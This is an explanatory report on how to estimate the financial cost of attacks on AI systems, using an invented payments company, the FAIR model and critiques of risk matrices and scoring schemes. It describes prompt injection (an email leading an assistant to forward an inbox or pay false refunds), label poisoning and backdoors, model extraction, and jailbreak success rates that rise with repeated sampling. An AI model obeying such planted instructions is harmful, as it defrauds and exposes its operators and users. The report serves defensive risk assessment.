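# Attacks on AI systems in an operational risk assessment: adversarial manipulation, data poisoning and model theft

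## What operational risk is and how attacks on AI systems enter it

Organisations use AI systems to score loan applicants, filter email, pay refunds and recognise road signs, and people who would gain from a wrong decision sometimes try to cause one. They craft inputs that mislead the system, tamper with the data it learns from, or copy the model and exploit it elsewhere. Operational risk assessment estimates what such events could cost an organisation, alongside fire, fraud and computer failure. It covers how many losses to expect in a year, how large each would be, and how much the organisation could lose in a bad year. Security tests of AI systems seldom provide these estimates. A tester typically reports the share of attacks that succeeded, and a finance director cannot use that figure to set a budget without estimates of how often real attackers will try and how much a successful attack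 costs.

### Measuring operational risk

The standard definition of operational risk comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a chapter of the international rules on bank capital (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". An attack on an AI system can fall under several of these categories at once. For example, an attack by a criminal outside the company is an external event, the model it misleads is a failed system, and a clerk who approves the result without reading it is part of a failed process.

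The Basel definition of operational risk includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The exclusion of reputational risk matters a good deal for AI systems, because a chatbot that insults customers may cost a company more in lost business than in losses the definition counts. A company outside banking can add reputational loss, but it should list that loss separately so that readers can compare its total with other companies' totals.

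An operational risk figure counts only the organisation's own losses. It includes harm to a customer only if the customer sues, a regulator imposes a fine or the company pays compensation, so a low figure is not evidence that a system is harmless. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) observes the same bias in assessments of software risk, which have mostly dealt with consequences for the organisation and neglected the people whom the software affects. In one taxonomy of twelve software risks that the paper discusses, only one, safety, concerns users, society or the environment.

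A loss event is an event that costs the organisation money. Its frequency is the number of such events to expect in a year, and its severity is the cost of one. Take an invented mail-order firm whose only operational losses come from fraudulent refunds, with never more than one loss event in a year. A hundred typical years look like this:

| Years out of 100 | Loss in each of those years |
|---|---|
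| 80 | $0 |
| 15 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $5,000,000 |

A loss event occurs in 20 years out of 100, so the frequency is 0.2 a year, and the average severity of those 20 events is $525,000. The expected annual loss is the product of the two, $105,000. This is an average over all 100 years, including the 80 without a loss, and no single year costs that amount. Value at risk is the amount that the firm's annual loss does not exceed in a stated share of years. At 95% it is $100,000, because 95 of the 100 years cost that much or less. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years. The worst five cost $9 million in total, so the expected shortfall is $1.8 million.

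Value at risk is slightly below the expected annual loss here because it depends only on the loss in the 95th year. If the single worst year cost $50 million, the expected annual loss would rise to $555,000 and the expected shortfall to $10.8 million, but the value at risk would stay at $100,000. Value at risk alone is therefore a poor guide to attacks that rarely succeed but could be ruinous.

Under the Basel rules in effect since January 2023, banks no longer use internal models of this kind to calculate the capital they must hold against operational risk. Organisations now use the estimates for their own decisions about controls, insurance and whether to run a system.

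### Robustness and information security

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working correctly when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings, by accident or on purpose. Information security means protecting the confidentiality of data and systems (outsiders cannot read them), their integrity (outsiders cannot alter them) and their availability (they work when people need them). For an AI system, this includes protecting the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Robustness and security overlap, but a system can have one without the other.

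An attacker can fool an AI system without breaking into it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites well-known cases in which small changes to images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Someone who alters a road sign does not need a password or access to the car maker's files. Conversely, a thief who breaks in can copy a model's weights without changing how the model behaves. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness tests typically compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on disturbed data. Such tests would not reveal the theft, because it changes neither.

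Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under this division, misreading a snow-covered stop sign is a robustness problem and misreading a doctored one is a cybersecurity problem, even if the model misreads both for the same reason.

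Nolte and colleagues call the split between intentional and unintentional causes artificial. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both, and machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the AI Act, follows the researchers' usage and divides robustness into adversarial and natural kinds. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also includes adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misjudges them) under robustness, because they generally reflect weaknesses in the model that matter even when nobody is attacking. That seems the better reason for keeping the term broad, since a single weakness can cause losses with or without an attack. The cause still matters for estimating frequency, because an attacker, unlike snow, may choose the intersection where the harm will be greatest.

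It is less clear whether Article 15 covers model theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads it as concerned with interference in deployed systems rather than with theft or copying of the model, whereas Nolte and colleagues count theft of weights among the threats it addresses. The wording partly supports both readings. Paragraph 5 opens with attempts to "alter" a system, which theft does not do, but its closing list includes "confidentiality attacks". A company that bases its list of losses on the article could easily leave out theft, even though omitting it would not reduce the loss.

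### Three classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, training or deployment, and by the property that the attack violates. (They write "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality".)

Adversarial manipulation means crafting a deployed system's inputs, as with the doctored stop sign, so that it gives an output or takes an action its operator does not want. With language models, the most common form is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text the model reads. An email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant may do it, because such models receive their operator's instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. Prompt injection mainly damages integrity, in the broad sense that the system performs the attacker's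 task instead of its own, even though nobody has altered a stored file. Forwarding the inbox also breaches confidentiality. Prompt injection can damage availability too, if the planted text makes the model do a long, pointless task before it answers.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a system learns from or looks up, so that its later behaviour changes. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. The attacker acts during training, but the harm usually appears in deployment, possibly long afterwards. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance leaves users without a reliable service, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a loss of availability.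 Poisoning that changes only selected answers damages integrity. One example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Poisoning is hard in practice because it requires some control over the training process, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept learning after release. Many language models, however, draw on a collection of documents each time they answer, and an attacker who can add one document to it needs no access to training. The taxonomy classifies this attack as prompt injection. It fits equally well under poisoning because the attacker tampers with stored data, so an assessor must avoid counting it in both categories.

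Model theft is obtaining a model without permission. The thief may copy the weights or use model extraction, which means building a working copy from the model's answers to many queries. For example, a rival could buy ordinary access to a credit-scoring service, record its answers and train a substitute on them. Researchers first demonstrated extraction against several online machine-learning services. Model theft breaches confidentiality. A thief can copy weights at any time after training, but can extract a model only once it is deployed and answering queries. Theft can also lead to further losses, because an attacker who has the weights can prepare stronger manipulations of the original model.

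Some of these attacks exploit weaknesses that are not specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is specific to AI if replacing the AI model with a system of hand-written rules would remove it. Prompt injection meets this test, but the theft of model weights with a stolen password does not, since the same password would have given access to any other file. The loss belongs in the assessment either way, but the frequency of password-based theft depends on the company's ordinary defences, which it probably knows more about.

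### The FAIR model

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks gives no probabilities or costs, and they deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide what to do about the attacks. They stress that the widely used learning algorithms have no proof of security and that most defences are based on experience of what seems to work. Whoever assesses the risk therefore has to estimate the chance that an attack will still succeed after any defence is in place.

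Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a widely used way of breaking that estimate into parts. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets it out as a tree, which amounts to this arithmetic:

- Risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude
- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
- Loss magnitude = primary loss + secondary loss

A threat event is one attempt, or one campaign of attempts, whether or not it causes loss. Susceptibility, which older texts call vulnerability, is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. Primary loss is the organisation's loss directly from the event, such as stolen money, staff time and interrupted business. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of others, such as customers who leave or a regulator that imposes a fine. Analysts weight secondary loss by its probability, because not every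 loss event leads to it.

Suppose the mail-order firm lets a language model approve refunds, and criminals mount 40 campaigns of planted instructions against it each year. If one campaign in 200 ends in a loss, susceptibility is 0.5% and the firm should expect 0.2 loss events a year. At $525,000 per event, the expected annual loss is again $105,000. This calculation gives only the average. A firm that lost $1,000 on 105 occasions every year would have the same expected annual loss but no bad years, so calculating value at risk and expected shortfall requires the full distribution of outcomes.

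The FAIR Institute lists prompt injection, model evasion and training data poisoning among its attack methods. It has no separate entry for model theft, which has to be recorded as the loss of an asset, under trade secrets. Its framework also counts reputational damage as a loss, which the Basel Committee leaves out.

Security measurements can enter the tree at three places. Attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that the testers judged successful, is an input to susceptibility but rarely equals it. Suppose one test campaign in ten gets the firm's model to approve a false refund, and payment staff then catch 19 of every 20 such approvals. Susceptibility is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. Entering the test result directly would overstate the expected loss twentyfold. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) places accuracy and robustness one level further down,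 as part of "resistance strength", which a FAIR analyst compares with the attacker's capability to derive susceptibility. That comparison requires a common scale, so starting from the measured rate is simpler where a relevant test exists.

Time to detection is part of loss magnitude whenever a loss grows until somebody notices it. If a successful campaign costs the firm $20,000 a day, the three sizes of loss in the table correspond to 5, 50 and 250 days without detection. Monitoring that ended every campaign by day 50 would cut the expected annual loss to $65,000 and the expected shortfall to $1 million, but it would not change the value at risk.

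The cost of an attack affects threat event frequency, but this is the loosest of the three connections. Nobody spends $50,000 preparing a fraud that will bring in $5,000, and Vassilev and colleagues accept that testing before release can make an attack so difficult that would-be attackers are unable or unwilling to spend what it takes. But no formula converts a higher cost into the number of attempts it prevents, because that number depends on what else the attackers could do with their time. An analyst also risks counting the added cost twice. Testers with a fixed budget will succeed less often once attacks become more expensive, so their success rate already reflects part of that cost. An analyst who also lowers the threat event frequency has to be sure that the reduction covers only people who no longer try.

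## Defining the loss scenarios and choosing a scale

A loss scenario describes an event definite enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. It names an attacker, an asset, a method, the effect on the system and the resulting loss. An estimate needs this detail because nobody can estimate what prompt injection costs in general. Lebo, in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, uses a shorter form (threat, asset, effect) and gives a sample result: a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive company information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The expected annual loss is therefore $250,000, and a sceptic can dispute the probability separately from the cost.

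### The payments company

This example uses an invented payments company and invented figures. The company processes 20 million card payments a year for 2,000 online shops, at an average of $50 each, or $1 billion in total. It guarantees every payment it approves, so it bears the loss when one turns out to be fraudulent. These losses total $1 million in an ordinary year, or 0.1% of the value it processes.

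The company runs two AI systems. One is a fraud classifier, which scores each payment from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. Shops can see the scores through an interface, which they also use to check an order before charging the card. Every week the company retrains the classifier on recent payments, using reports from cardholders and shops to label each one fraudulent or genuine. The other system is a support agent, a language model from an outside supplier. It reads 300,000 emails a year, looks up payments and can issue refunds of up to $500 without human approval.

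The first step is to list what an attacker could want or tamper with. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) identifies eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. Others are easier to forget, such as the results of a developer's own tests, which would show an attacker where the model is weak, and the details that accompany an output, such as a confidence score. The payments company's fraud scores belong in that last group, because an attacker learns much more from a score of 79 than from the word "approved".

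The next step is to list the access points and who can reach them. Anyone can write to the support inbox, cardholders and shops can file fraud reports, and anyone with a shop's account can query the scoring interface. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish several degrees of access, which is useful because attackers often need only weak access. A stranger who emails the support agent cannot rewrite its instructions but can add text to what it reads, which is enough for prompt injection. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) provides a coarser check for omissions. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, and requires that every risk be dealt with in at least one of the four.

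From these lists the company writes three scenarios:

| | A: refund fraud | B: label poisoning | C: classifier extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Fraudster with an email account | Fraud ring that controls some shops and cardholder accounts | Criminal with access to a shop's account |
| Asset | Refund money | Training labels | The classifier's learned decision rules |
| Access point | Support inbox | Fraud reports | Scoring interface |
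| Method | Prompt injection in an email | False reports that enter the weekly retraining | Model extraction from many queries |
| Effect | The agent pays a refund that it should not | The classifier stops blocking one kind of fraudulent payment | The criminal has a working copy |
| Loss | Refunds and staff time | Extra fraud until discovery, then cleaning the labels and retraining | Extra fraud prepared with the copy, replacing the classifier, lost commercial value |

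"Extra" fraud means fraud above the usual $1 million, which the company already budgets for. Counting that $1 million again in scenario B or C would overstate the scenario's loss.

### Using attack taxonomies to find scenarios

A company's own list will leave out attacks that nobody on its staff has heard of. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a quick way to fill the gaps, because its two stages and three security properties give six combinations to consider for each system. For the fraud classifier, an attack on integrity during training is scenario B, and an attack on confidentiality during deployment is scenario C. An attack on integrity during deployment could be card thieves adjusting their payments by trial and error until some pass. Thieves already do this, so the usual $1 million includes these losses and the company does not add a fourth scenario. An attack on availability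 during deployment could be a flood of queries that slows scoring, which the company can leave to its existing assessment of computer outages.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has more detail. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it, drawing on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security testers. ATLAS groups techniques under "tactics", the attacker's aim at each step. One tactic concerns the attacker's level of access to the model. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* explains that somebody who can only query a public interface is in a very different position from somebody who holds the weights. The company should therefore ask what each of its 2,000 shops can see, and whether all of them need the exact score.

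ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor can rank these techniques below those with evidence from real incidents, but should keep them on the list. The catalogue had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, by CyberDefenders' count, about 101 in the May 2026 release, so an assessment should record which release it used. A longer catalogue does not in itself mean that the risk is higher.

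MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The MITRE team matched the patterns it found to ATLAS techniques, drew the resulting sequences of steps and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers depend. These sequences are useful for writing scenarios because they show where a defence could interrupt the attack.

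Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend starting from the assets rather than from a catalogue of attacks. The defender works out once what each weakness would let an attacker do to the assets, then checks which attacks become possible. They object that starting from a catalogue requires the defender to re-examine the product for every attack and to see into every part of the system. The payments company could hardly see into every part of its support agent, whose model belongs to a supplier. For a company with two AI systems, starting from the assets seems better, with ATLAS as a check at the end.

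### One root cause, one scenario

The entries in such lists overlap. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, acknowledges that the ten core risks on its list for AI agents often overlap or reinforce each other. An email that makes the support agent pay a false refund fits at least two, "tool misuse" and "goal and instruction manipulation", and is also a prompt injection. If the company created a separate scenario under each name, it would count the same $500 loss three times.

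To prevent this, the assessor defines one scenario for each root cause. The root cause is the first thing the attacker gains that the company should have denied them, and all the losses that follow from it belong to the same scenario. The assessor finds it by working backwards from the loss along the links that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe. An attacker who can change the training data can influence the model, and one who can change an input can influence the output.

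If a criminal extracts the classifier and uses the copy to design payments that will pass, the loss belongs to scenario C because it began with the extraction, even though it looks like any other card fraud on the company's books. Scenario B also ends in extra fraud, but it stays separate because cleaning the training labels would not stop extraction. If fraud jumps by $200,000 and investigators cannot tell which attack caused it, the company may divide the sum between the two scenarios but must not enter the full amount in both. If a thief copies the weights with a stolen password, the root cause is the password theft, so the loss belongs with the company's other password thefts.

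*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents a taxonomy designed for financial estimates. It has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (declining accuracy as real-world data change), supply chain, and threats to intellectual property. Huwyler links the domains to five categories of loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation), which makes it easier to notice a missing cost. But the domains do not follow the root-cause rule. Extraction appears under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property, and an open-source model with a backdoor could go under either poisoning or supply chain.

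Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 in the public AI Incident Database, and all of them fitted the taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%). Huwyler does not give the domains of the other nine.

The 61% is the share of incidents in the misuse domain, which is broader than attacks on companies' AI systems. Huwyler files prompt injection there, but also deepfakes and disinformation, where AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target. Without a breakdown of the 81 incidents, we can't tell how many were prompt injections.

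Publicly reported incidents are also a biased sample. Disinformation is meant to be seen, but a company that finds poisoned labels has good reason not to disclose them, and a company whose model has been extracted may never find out. Huwyler concedes that the low counts for biases and drift probably reflect what companies choose not to disclose, although the paper's methods section inconsistently lists biases among the two most common failures. Incident databases can still help estimate frequency, but the payments company cannot take its frequencies from these percentages.

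### Risk matrices

Once the company has written the scenarios, it has to choose a scale for measuring them. The most familiar choice is a risk matrix, a grid with frequency on one side, severity on the other and a colour in each cell.

Suppose that in a risk matrix, a yearly probability below 10% is "unlikely", one from 10% to 50% is "possible", and a loss between $100,000 and $1 million is "moderate". Unlikely moderate losses are green and possible moderate losses are yellow. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 is then green, with an expected loss of $81,000, while a 12% chance of losing $110,000 is yellow, with an expected loss of only $13,200. Within the yellow cell alone, expected losses range from $10,000 to $500,000.

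Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics and found that these weaknesses are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because categorising an uncertain loss takes judgement. Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can produce decisions worse than random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent losses tend to be small and rare ones large. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, adds that such mixtures are quite common. The payments company probably has one, because no single refund in scenario A can exceed $500 but criminals could try for one every day, whereas an extraction might happen once in many years and cost far more.

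Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices because they produce timely results in a workshop and present complex information concisely, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, a milder conclusion than the findings might suggest. A matrix is a reasonable way to choose which risks a meeting should discuss first, but it cannot establish whether a control is worth its price.

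Colour ratings also cannot be added meaningfully. Colours, and the numbers that often stand in for them, form an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without fixing the distances between them. Suppose low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3. Two medium risks then total 4, and so do one low and one high. But the numbers 1, 2 and 10 preserve the same order, and they give totals of 4 and 11. With 1, 5 and 6, the totals are 10 and 7. The choice of numbers therefore determines which pair looks worse. Multiplying a likelihood rating by an impact rating has the same defect.

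### Severity scores and composite scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10, and security teams use it to decide what to repair first. A high score means a weakness is serious, but it does not estimate how many attacks a particular company should expect or how much money the company would lose.

OWASP has adapted CVSS to AI agents, and *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 in March. The system takes the CVSS score as a minimum and adds an uplift based on ten features of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on it. The support agent would get 1 for autonomy under OWASP's criteria, because it pays refunds without a human co-signing, and 1 for language, because the text of an email drives its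 actions. It would get perhaps 0.5 for tools, because it can move money but only within narrow limits.

OWASP warns users not to average the scores or read much into the decimals. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "critical", but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because one is "medium" and the other "high". This is a sensible way to organise a repair queue, although it brings back the arbitrary boundaries of the matrix. The scores can help the company rank weaknesses in its support agent, but they can't be used to compare scenario A with B and C, because the fraud classifier is not an agent.

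Composite scores try to cover more of the risk in one number. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, score attacks on a particular system by a particular kind of attacker. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about how feasible the attacks are and how much harm they would do, and a dataset of published experiments supplies success rates for similar attacks. Leaving aside the separate treatment of digital and physical attacks, the formula is:

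Score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

For one online marketplace's review-ranking model, FRAME gave its highest score, 5.98, to an attacker who submits many versions of a review and observes which ones the model places near the top. Three experts gave FRAME's rankings across six real systems an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. That rating is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts saw FRAME's output before they rated it, and nobody compared the scores with later attacks or losses.

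FRAME's scores also mean little outside the system they describe. As written, the formula rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on each system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If a company made every attack half as feasible, the scores would hardly change. The adjustment for a new defence is doubtful too. When retraining on manipulated examples cuts an attack's success rate to 30%, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by 0.3. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that rate was 60%, the attack now succeeds half as often, so the score should fall by half, not by 70%. FRAME can help a company choose which attacks to test first on one system, but it is unsuitable for judging how much a defence has achieved.

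Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, give 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities a score between 0 and 1. They rate likelihood (L) from the number of reported incidents and impact (I) from the seriousness of the harm, each on a scale up to 5, and convert the product into a severity value:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k sets the steepness of the curve, and the published values correspond to a k of 0.12. The severity value from the curve makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the system's circumstances, such as how strictly the law regulates it and how much risk remains after safeguards.

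For a general-purpose public chatbot, those five ratings alone contribute 0.438 to the score. Two groups with a likelihood of zero therefore still score 0.438, while the highest score of all 29 is only 0.770. The curve makes the most dangerous combinations stand out less, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues intend. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to the severity value, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

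In the same chatbot example, prompt injection and training data poisoning both score 0.756, label manipulation scores 0.705 and model extraction 0.617. Scenario B fits both data poisoning and label manipulation, so it either ties with scenario A or ranks below it, depending on which category the assessor chooses. The likelihood ratings are also uncertain. Muhammad and colleagues report sorting more than 1,200 incidents into the groups, but their published counts add up to 624. Their simulation shows how much the score changes when its inputs vary, but it does not give a range of dollar losses. CORTEX might help a company with dozens of AI systems choose which to review first, if the company treats small differences in score as ties.

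### Money

A dollar means the same in every scenario, so the company can add the expected annual losses of A, B and C, even if the three are connected, and compare the total with its other operational risks. Values at risk can't be added this way, so combining bad years takes a simulation. Using dollars also lets the company compare a control's price with its benefit. A control that costs $30,000 a year is worth buying, on average, if it cuts expected annual losses by $50,000. A fall in a score from 0.756 to 0.705 can't be compared with the price in this way.

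A company that has never detected a model extraction has to guess its frequency whether it uses words or numbers, so thin data, the usual objection to numbers, are a problem for both. Rating an extraction "unlikely" takes the same guess as giving it a probability below 10%, and hides how uncertain that guess is. A dollar figure can also make a guess look like a measurement, but a range such as "between once in 50 years and once in 2 years" shows the uncertainty, and later evidence can narrow it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that matrices are praised as the tool of choice when there is little or no data, but argues that they are badly flawed.

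Still, good ranges take time from people who know the system, and many scenarios in a list drawn from a catalogue of 101 techniques will not justify that time. Rough scores can put a long list in order without cost estimates, as long as nobody adds the scores up and somebody checks the lowest-ranked scenarios for rare but ruinous events. The payments company uses high, medium and low ratings to choose scenarios A, B and C, then estimates all three in dollars.

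## Measuring how well a system resists manipulated inputs

To estimate scenario A, the payments company needs to know how often a planted instruction gets its support agent to pay a false refund. For scenario C, it needs to know how much a copy of its fraud classifier would help an attacker design payments that pass. Both estimates start from a test in which someone manipulates the system's inputs and counts the failures. The test methods differ because a payment is a short row of numbers and an email can contain any text.

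### Classifiers

Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each input up to a stated limit, called the perturbation size. The figure is meaningless without this limit, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing the whole input. Tests on images often limit the change in each pixel's brightness to 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice.

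For the fraud classifier, the limit should reflect what a thief can change, such as the amount of a purchase but not the card's history. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 fraudulent payments, the classifier blocks 900 when they are unaltered. When testers change the amounts by up to 10%, 180 of those 900 get through, so accuracy under attack is 72%. With changes of up to 30%, 450 get through and accuracy falls to 45%.

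The quantity that such a test estimates is the adversarial risk, the expected worst-case loss within a neighbourhood of the input:

Adversarial risk = E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every change δ of size ε or less

Here f is the classifier, x an input, y its correct label, ε the perturbation size and L the loss from a wrong answer. The maximum selects the most damaging permitted change to each input, and E averages the result over all inputs. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, adversarial risk is 1 minus accuracy under attack, which is 28% at the 10% limit.

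Testers can rarely try every permitted change, so they miss some damaging ones. The true accuracy is therefore at most the measured 72%. This figure is also an average, so it does not mean that 72% of attempted frauds will fail. A thief who discovers one kind of payment that passes will keep making that kind.

A certified radius gives a floor instead. It is a distance around a particular input within which, according to a mathematical proof, no change can alter the classifier's answer. One common way to obtain it is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. The radius is then:

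Radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p is 90% and 0.58 when p is 99%, in the same units as the inputs. Adding more noise can extend the radius, but it also blurs real differences between inputs, so accuracy on ordinary inputs tends to fall.

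If the company could prove that 500 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments stay blocked under any change of up to 10% to the amount, the true accuracy under attack would lie between 50% and 72%. The proof would cover only changes to the amount, so it would not apply to a thief who switches to a different delivery address.

Scenario C calls for two versions of the test. In one, the testers see only the scores that a shop sees and may make a limited number of queries. In the other, they have the classifier itself. The difference in accuracy under attack between the two roughly measures how much a perfect copy would help a criminal.

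### Language models and agents

Text has no useful equivalent of a small perturbation, because one added word can reverse the meaning of an email and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Testers of language models therefore count successful attacks and report an attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate can change from one session to the next, so a tester should repeat the run. (Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.)

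The main difficulty is deciding what to count. An attack success rate per attempt is the share of individual attempts that succeed. A rate after k attempts is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k attempts. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which any attempt succeeded, so it also depends on how many attempts the testers made in each.

These rates can differ widely. VentureBeat cites an example from the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

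The attack success rate per attempt does not by itself determine the rate after k attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the 17.8% per attempt for Opus 4.6, eight attempts would reach 79%. The attacks took 200 attempts to reach that rate, which suggests that some test situations were easy to attack and others very hard.

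Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives two figures from a contest involving 50 agents: a 100% attack success rate and one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both can be correct, since the 100% presumably counts agents or goals that somebody eventually broke. A company that used 100% as the chance that a single email succeeds would overstate that chance 25-fold.

Resisting attacks can also make a system less useful. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A test should therefore include genuine requests and report the false refusals (genuine requests the system turns down) and the lost task success (the fall in the share of ordinary jobs it completes). If a new filter wrongly blocked 2% of the support agent's 300,000 emails a year, staff would have 6,000 more to handle.

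Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which PromptGuard, a detection tool, let slightly fewer attacks through than PIPETTE, a training method. A buyer who saw only the attack success rates would therefore have chosen PromptGuard, but it discards any document it flags, including the data the agent needs. In one test on a small model under attack, the agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks. The same model trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking, up from 61.86% before the training.

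### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. They define a threat model by the criteria for success, a distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. A test uses observable substitutes for the first two: a judge (a person or program that marks each response) for the criteria, and a sample of goals for the distribution.

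Two success rates are comparable only if they measure comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity validly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. A new treatment isn't shown to be better just because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate.

One example comes from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. In a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had 31%. But the testers took 392 responses to each prompt for Generation Exploitation and counted the prompt as a success if the best one passed. They took only one response per prompt for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once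 in 392 tries.

To separate the effect of the attack method from the effect of the number of tries, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They varied how the model picks its words, using 49 settings, and took 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words.

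The reason is how the 20% is spread over the prompts. Suppose 20 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If each of the 100 prompts instead succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is also 20%, but practically every prompt succeeds at least once in 49 tries. In the experiment, a higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed on a given try, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A prompt with a 5% chance per try has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

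Repeating an unaltered prompt can succeed almost as often as some sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues and put each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged successful. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate.

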